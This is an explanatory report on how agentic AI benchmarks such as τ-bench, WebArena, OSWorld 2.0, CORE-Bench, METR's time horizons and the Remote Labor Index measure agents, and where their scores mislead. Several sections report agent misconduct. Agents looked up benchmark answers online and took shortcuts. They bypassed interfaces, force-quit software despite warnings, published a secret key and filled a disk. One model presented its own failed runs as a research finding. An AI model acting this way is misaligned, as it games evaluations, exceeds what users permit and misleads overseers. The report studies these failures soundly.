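Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no checks on a benchmark's tasks, checkers and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

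The best-known example is τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker only confirms that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty response passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

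| Benchmark | Flaw | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a judge that accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests with too little variety | 31% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Tests not properly isolated from the agent | Up to 100% without solving a task |
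| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites | 28% too low |

Some of these estimates are worst cases. A useless agent can score 38% on τ-bench, but a real agent that understood the rules and refused those requests deserved its credit. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken, but an agent would lose 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

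A good result on the checklist doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark either. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity. They warned that its tests accepted some wrong patches, but OpenAI's audit later found many tests that rejected correct solutions.

Developers have started to report how their own benchmarks measure up to the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Kadu and colleagues go further and test each task before any agent attempts it. They run a script that should succeed and scripts with a known weakness that should fail, and they give the checker corrupted results that it should reject.

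In one of the tasks from Kadu and colleagues, a clinic changes the location of a session after the agent has read it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when nothing drew its attention to the change, and in 15 of 16 when the review page displayed the current location. A script had already completed the task, so they could attribute the zero to the agent rather than to a broken test.

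### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and replaced the loose text matching. An agent now reports, in a fixed format, what kind of task it did, whether it succeeded and what data it found. The checker has rules for common types of data, so it treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month.

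The original checkers passed some attempts that should have failed and failed some that should have passed. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes an agent that misunderstands a request for data and only opens the page where the data is. The original benchmark passed this attempt because the agent had reached the right page, while the repaired one fails it. For the baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues tested, the repairs also reduced the number of wrongly failed attempts by about 11%. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, including GPT-5.4's on the repaired benchmark and CUA's on the original.

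AgentRewardBench, which supplied the web attempts for Dong and colleagues' audit, compared the scripted checks in common benchmarks with expert verdicts. It similarly found that the checks tend to underreport agents' success rates.

Replacing scripts with a model judge doesn't necessarily fix this. WebJudge, for instance, rejected about half of the real successes on other benchmarks. However, *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on older website designs, reports 99.87% agreement between its scripts and a GPT-5.1 judge. Both could still accept the same wrong answer, so agreement with people is better evidence.

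The repaired WebArena also has a new limitation. For tasks that change something on a site, its checker looks for the request a browser would send. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that uses the sites' programming interfaces instead. If Baya created the forum post a user asked for, the checker wouldn't count it as a success. Baya's developers had to combine the repaired instructions with outcome checks from the original benchmark, and ran 581 of the tasks.

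### Simple baselines and tailored agents

A valid score can still mislead readers about why an agent did well. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debugged their code, reflected on errors or explored alternative solutions. The researchers compared them with a much simpler method, which asked the model again up to five times, increasing the randomness slightly each time, until the code passed the example tests.

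The simple method was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more to run than the simple method, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had shown little evidence that reflection or debugging caused the gains, because none had tried simply asking the model again. They say these techniques might help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench, so the result mainly supports comparing agents at equal cost.

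*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has since put this into practice by reporting cost alongside accuracy for 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues were also concerned about agents built around a benchmark's own tasks. Held-out tests, which developers don't see while building their agents, can guard against this. But only 5 of the 17 benchmarks Kapoor's team reviewed had or planned a suitable held-out set. A benchmark for web agents in general would need to hold out whole tasks, such as ones on unfamiliar sites, and only 1 of the 8 benchmarks with that aim did this.

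SteP, then the top agent on WebArena's leaderboard at 35.8%, relies partly on hand-written instructions specific to the benchmark's sites. To open someone's profile on the forum, for example, it adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This works perfectly on WebArena's forum, but it would fail if the forum changed its addresses, and it doesn't help on other sites. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this design was reasonable for SteP's purpose of doing known tasks well, but 35.8% shouldn't be read as its likely success rate on the web.

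Kapoor and colleagues also found ordinary errors. SteP's evaluation left out eight tasks and marked some failures as successes. WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does the posting tasks one after another fails more of them. When they repeated published evaluations five times, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs.

### Passing without doing the work

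Some agents pass by finding the answer instead of doing the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to search the records of agents' attempts and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark online and read the correct answers there. The researchers also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that one scaffold for τ-bench contained leaked test data, so they discarded its results.

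In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found more such cases in CORE-Bench Hard, whose tasks give an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and ask it to reproduce a result. In 20 of the 45 tasks, the agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file that already contained it. They also found 15 tasks with errors such as a wrong reference answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems, which is one reason a benchmark can seem sound for years before its flaws become apparent.

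A success rate doesn't measure any of this, so someone has to read the trajectories. Even that isn't a complete safeguard. Nadgir and colleagues point out that an automated search of trajectories finds only the kinds of behaviour it was set up to detect.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Even a perfect checker leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks an agent might face. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

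1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-4's score of 14.41% on WebArena's 812 tasks has a margin of error of 2.4 points either way. A score of 60% on a 300-task benchmark such as Online-Mind2Web has a margin of 5.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 7.8 points if the agents attempted separate samples of tasks.

WebArena's true margin of error is larger than 2.4 points because its tasks aren't independent. They come from 241 templates, and an agent that can do one version of a task can often do the others. If all versions of a template always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would amount to about 241 tasks and the margin would be about 4.4 points. The true margin should be between these two figures. El Hattami and colleagues therefore average the results within each template before calculating 95% intervals.

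Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise, provided that the results for each task are available. Suppose that one agent solves 186 of 300 tasks and another solves 174, a difference of four percentage points. If their results differ on only 30 tasks, the first agent solved 21 of those and the second solved the other 9. Flipping a fair coin 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If their results differ on 100 tasks, the split is 56 to 44, and 100 flips would give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, but only the first case is reasonable evidence that one agent is better.

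The simple formula fails for perfect scores because it gives them a margin of zero. Nadgir and colleagues used a better method, the Wilson interval, for their repaired CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks. An agent that solved all 39 had an interval from 91.0% to 100%, and one that scored 84.6% had an interval from 70.3% to 92.8%. The two intervals overlap slightly, even though the scores differ by about 15 points.

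None of these margins accounts for errors from faulty tasks or checkers. Adding more tasks with the same fault narrows the margin without making the estimate more accurate.

### Average success can hide inconsistency

Imagine two agents that both average 80%. The first has an 80% chance on every task. The second always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts every task five times, the results look very different:

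| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 33% | 80% |

The first agent is better for someone who can check the results and try again, but the second is much better for an unattended job that runs every night, because its user can learn which tasks to give it. You can't tell the two apart from a single run of the benchmark.

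Real agents fall between these extremes. SWE-agent solved nearly twice as many different tasks across six runs as it did in a typical single run.

Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents on CORE-Bench five more times each. The agents with higher average scores were also more consistent, though five agents are too few to establish a rule. The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, so a user couldn't have relied on it to decide which results to check.

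### What a flawed benchmark can still show

Developers usually abandon a benchmark once the best agents score close to 100% or too many faults come to light. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information. After they had repaired CORE-Bench, the top agent scored 100% and several others 97.4%, so accuracy no longer separated the leaders. Other measurements did:

- GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
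- GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold wasn't simply bad.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Five researchers also tested whether agents that do well on the benchmark are useful to people. They tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with an agent in 25 sessions and without one in another 25. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, since five of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did. But the participants were also authors of the study, and they had no independent way to check whether the reproductions were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents saved time, but weaker evidence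 about the quality of the work.

Rankings may also hold up when faults distort the scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds and found that a small subset of tasks could predict the order of agents well even when the scaffold changed, although its predictions of their scores got worse. The most useful tasks were those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This supports using an imperfect benchmark to rank agents, but not to estimate how often they'd succeed at real work. The ranking may still be wrong, as the results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent suggest.

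The argument for keeping old benchmarks is convincing for measuring cost and consistency, as long as the tasks are repaired first. Otherwise, a cheap agent that looks up the answers would appear efficient. Harder tests are still needed, because a benchmark that several agents complete almost perfectly can't show which of them could do more.

### What to check before comparing two scores

Two scores with the same benchmark's name beside them may come from quite different tests. Before treating the higher one as better, a reader should check:

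- **Which tasks the agents attempted.** *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because its developers couldn't download the Wikipedia data for the rest. *WebATLAS* (2025) uses the much smaller WebArena-Lite. "WebArena Verified Hard" had 137 tasks in the original paper and has 258 in ServiceNow's current release.
- **Who or what judged success.** For its WebArena score, *Surfer 2* (2025) included a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges among its checks, whereas the original benchmark used GPT-4 for some answers.
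- **What help the agent had.** *Surfer 2* also gave its agent extra instructions for each category of site, and OpenAI gave CUA tips for each site. Developers may also have practised on the test tasks.
- **Whether the scaffold, step budget and number of attempts match.** Before *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its models in the same scaffold.
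- **When the tests took place.** Websites change, answers leak into training data, and some companies replace the model behind a name without notice.
- **Whether the gap is larger than chance.** On 300 tasks, a lead of three or four points from a single run means little without the results for each task.
- **What each success cost.** If one agent needed ten attempts and another needed one, the scores alone don't show which is the better choice.

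## What happened when tasks grew from minutes to hours?

The median task in the first OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 could complete 83.5% of the tasks in the benchmark's repaired version. The same model completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Researchers have tested agents on longer tasks since 2023, and they still disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from length itself.

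### Early tests of autonomous work

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals asked whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to the obstacles it met. This was a safety question, because such an agent might be very hard to shut down.

Researchers tested four simple agents for dangerous abilities on 12 tasks, ranging from searching files for a password to tricking a particular person into revealing their login details. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that this result couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models.

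*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested more ordinary work. It simulates a small software firm with its own file storage, project tracker, code host and chat, where language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks come from jobs such as programming, finance and human resources. Each has checkpoints worth a number of points, and an attempt earns

score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0).

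An agent that earns 6 of 10 points therefore scores 0.30, whereas a plain partial score would be 0.60. In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3% and scored 39.3%. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask in the chat, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

### METR's time horizon

ARC Evals later became METR, which measures how long a task can get before a model usually fails. It works like this:

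1. People attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

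The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with an hour of work. It also doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

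METR has had to keep adding longer tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

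The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the new tasks, 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer.

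Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in the November update that had no checkable answers. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In 2025, METR compared several domains and found far shorter time horizons for graphical computer use than for software work. OSWorld can't show how much of that gap remains, because the best agents now complete most of its tasks, few of which are long.

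### Inside an OSWorld 2.0 task

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and people need more than an hour for 69.6% of them. In one, the user asks the agent to submit a claim for travel expenses. The agent has to:

1. read the company's reimbursement guide to learn the account codes and which documents to attach
2. find receipts and tickets in the user's email
3. match them to charges on the bank's website
4. look up the user's employee details in an earlier expense report, because the request doesn't include them
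5. revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through
6. notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it
7. check the claim and submit it

The benchmark has 31 self-hosted copies of websites, including the email, bank and expense sites. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts about the task.

The checker compares the final state with an average of 27.25 checkpoints, so the agent can do the work in any order. Programs award most of the points. A model judge decides 11.5% of the total, using yes-or-no questions, and never more than half of the points for one task. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible and fairly scored.

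The most distinctive features, the arriving messages and the simulated user, affect few tasks. 10 tasks change while the agent is working, and 6 test whether it asks for help. Far more tasks require combining information from several sources (46), precise visual work (45), working out something the request doesn't state (43) or keeping track of many items (43).

The tasks may also be less typical of professional work than they look. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, after learning the software from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

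### Results at launch

The agents worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. Some could send several actions in one step. The last column below shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
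| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | $258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

With only 108 tasks, the best score has a margin of error of almost 8 points either way, so the order of the top few agents is uncertain. GPT-5.5 wrote about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7, but their costs per completed task were similar. MiniMax M3 looks cheap mainly because it completed only about five tasks, which were probably among the easiest.

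Longer attempts earned more partial credit without finishing many more tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped build *OSWorld 2.0*, lists results for three step budgets on its page for the benchmark. When Opus 4.7 could take one action per step, its partial score rose from 20.3% at 150 steps to 39.8% at 300 and 49.1% at 500. The share of tasks it completed rose from 4.6% to 13.0%, then only to 13.9%. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks at all three budgets.

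Opus 4.8 averaged 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0 when partial credit was counted, but it got full marks on only 20.6% of the tasks, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes the gap between partial and full scores as a hard "last mile", which makes the agents sound closer to finishing than they were.

### Did length cause the failures?

Success rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task that takes longer.

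Compounding errors would explain some of this, but short tasks could be hard too. The researchers counted a task as hard for agents if five models' partial scores averaged below 30%. By that measure, 76.3% of the tasks that take people over two hours were hard, as were 44.4% of those that take under half an hour. The second figure is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, four of them hard.

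Agents struggled with one short task on a hotel booking site with a moving pop-up. An agent aims correctly at the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person closes it without thinking. More steps wouldn't solve this, because the agent looks at the screen too rarely.

### What agents lost along the way

The researchers found that agents could usually click and write code well enough, and more often failed because they lost track of what the task required. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaces one of the agent's rules while the agent is busy with something else. Another message then corrects the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following their first plan.

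GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval. These failures matched how each model generally worked. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen.

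Other agents guessed when they should have asked. When a visa application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form without contacting the user. In the expenses task, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim without checking it for wrong or missing fields.

No model spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The researchers expect more checking to bring large gains, but they didn't test this, and a model can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed. However, *LongHorizon-Harness* raised success rates on other long tasks by adding an independent auditor.

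### Side effects and shortcuts

An agent can do harm while completing a task, so *OSWorld 2.0* has separate safety checks that don't affect the score. In one attempt, the agent uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key that was in one of the project's files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

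The researchers also examined how the agents responded to obstacles in 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agent extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of the attempts and bypassed the interface a user would see in about 33%. One agent repeatedly force-quit the office software and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

These percentages aren't rates of harm, because reading a page's data with a script may be a sensible way to save time, and developers often give agents code tools for that purpose. Using a script becomes a problem when the agent does it to bypass a limit that the user or the application's owner would want it to respect.

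Newer models seem to misbehave less often. OpenAI tested several on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, without the extra protections in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. OpenAI designed the test, and the results don't show how often these models cause harm in ordinary use.

### Later scores and their settings

Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* rose quickly after June 2026, but developers ran the benchmark in different ways. The table draws on Snorkel's page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Steel.dev, which records the settings used for each score.

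| Agent | Version and settings | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release, official settings | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel's run | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Second entry on Snorkel's page, also at maximum effort | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular's own run | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
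| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Version 2.1, offline set | – | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 2.1, offline set | – | 89.3% |

Partial scores are not a reliable way to rank these agents, because the June and August releases have different tasks and grading, and the offline subset leaves out tasks that need internet access. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, so OpenAI used results from the official settings when it compared Claude models with its own.

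Scores for models that appear more than once suggest how much this matters. GPT-6 Astra scores about 7 points higher on version 2.1 than on the August subset. Snorkel's page lists two Opus 5 entries that differ by 13 points in tasks completed, with no explanation.

Even the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two agents. In Snorkel's run, Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. Epoch AI charts only the share of tasks completed, at 500 steps. That share is closer to what a user needs, but many developers now publish only partial scores. GPT-6 Astra's results in the *Hybrid Computer Use* tests showed that an agent can have a partial score above 70% and still fail most of the tasks.

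Comparisons within one developer's table are safer. On version 2.1, Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5% and Fable 5.2 at 89.3%. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the August subset, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Agents have almost certainly improved at this kind of work, but the share of tasks that Fable 5.2 finishes is still unclear.

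### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept an agent's work. Its 240 projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the agent's files to be at least as good.

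The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested three newer models on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it. Most projects had a budget of $50, but those using Claude Fable 5 had $150 because its tokens cost more.

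| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index appeared, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic. Better scaffolds and larger budgets probably explain part of the early rise, but with 240 projects, the jump to 41.3% is too large to be due to chance.

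The work is hard to grade automatically. The testers built an AI judge and calibrated it on projects by earlier agents, 3.3% of which human graders had passed. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human graders did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still weak at that kind of work.

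The index's results on task length also differ from METR's. Success didn't fall on tasks that take people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. Time horizons make more sense for software, where longer tasks tend to involve more of the same kind of work, than across many trades, where the kind of work can matter more than the amount.

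That evidence is fairly thin, however. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects (6.3%) and Fable 5 on 38 (15.8%). With those successes split across several time bands, each band has few, so a moderate decline could be hard to see.

### Epoch AI's own work

In an October trial, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards as for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

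*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected all of their outputs or sent them back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

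Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 was as good as a paid professional on about two-fifths of freelance projects but fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff. Both results can hold because the jobs differ, and matching one freelancer's files may be easier than meeting every item on an employer's list.

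Epoch's averages may also understate how much work it has handed to models. It dropped a basic charting task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay the same while models do more of the work.
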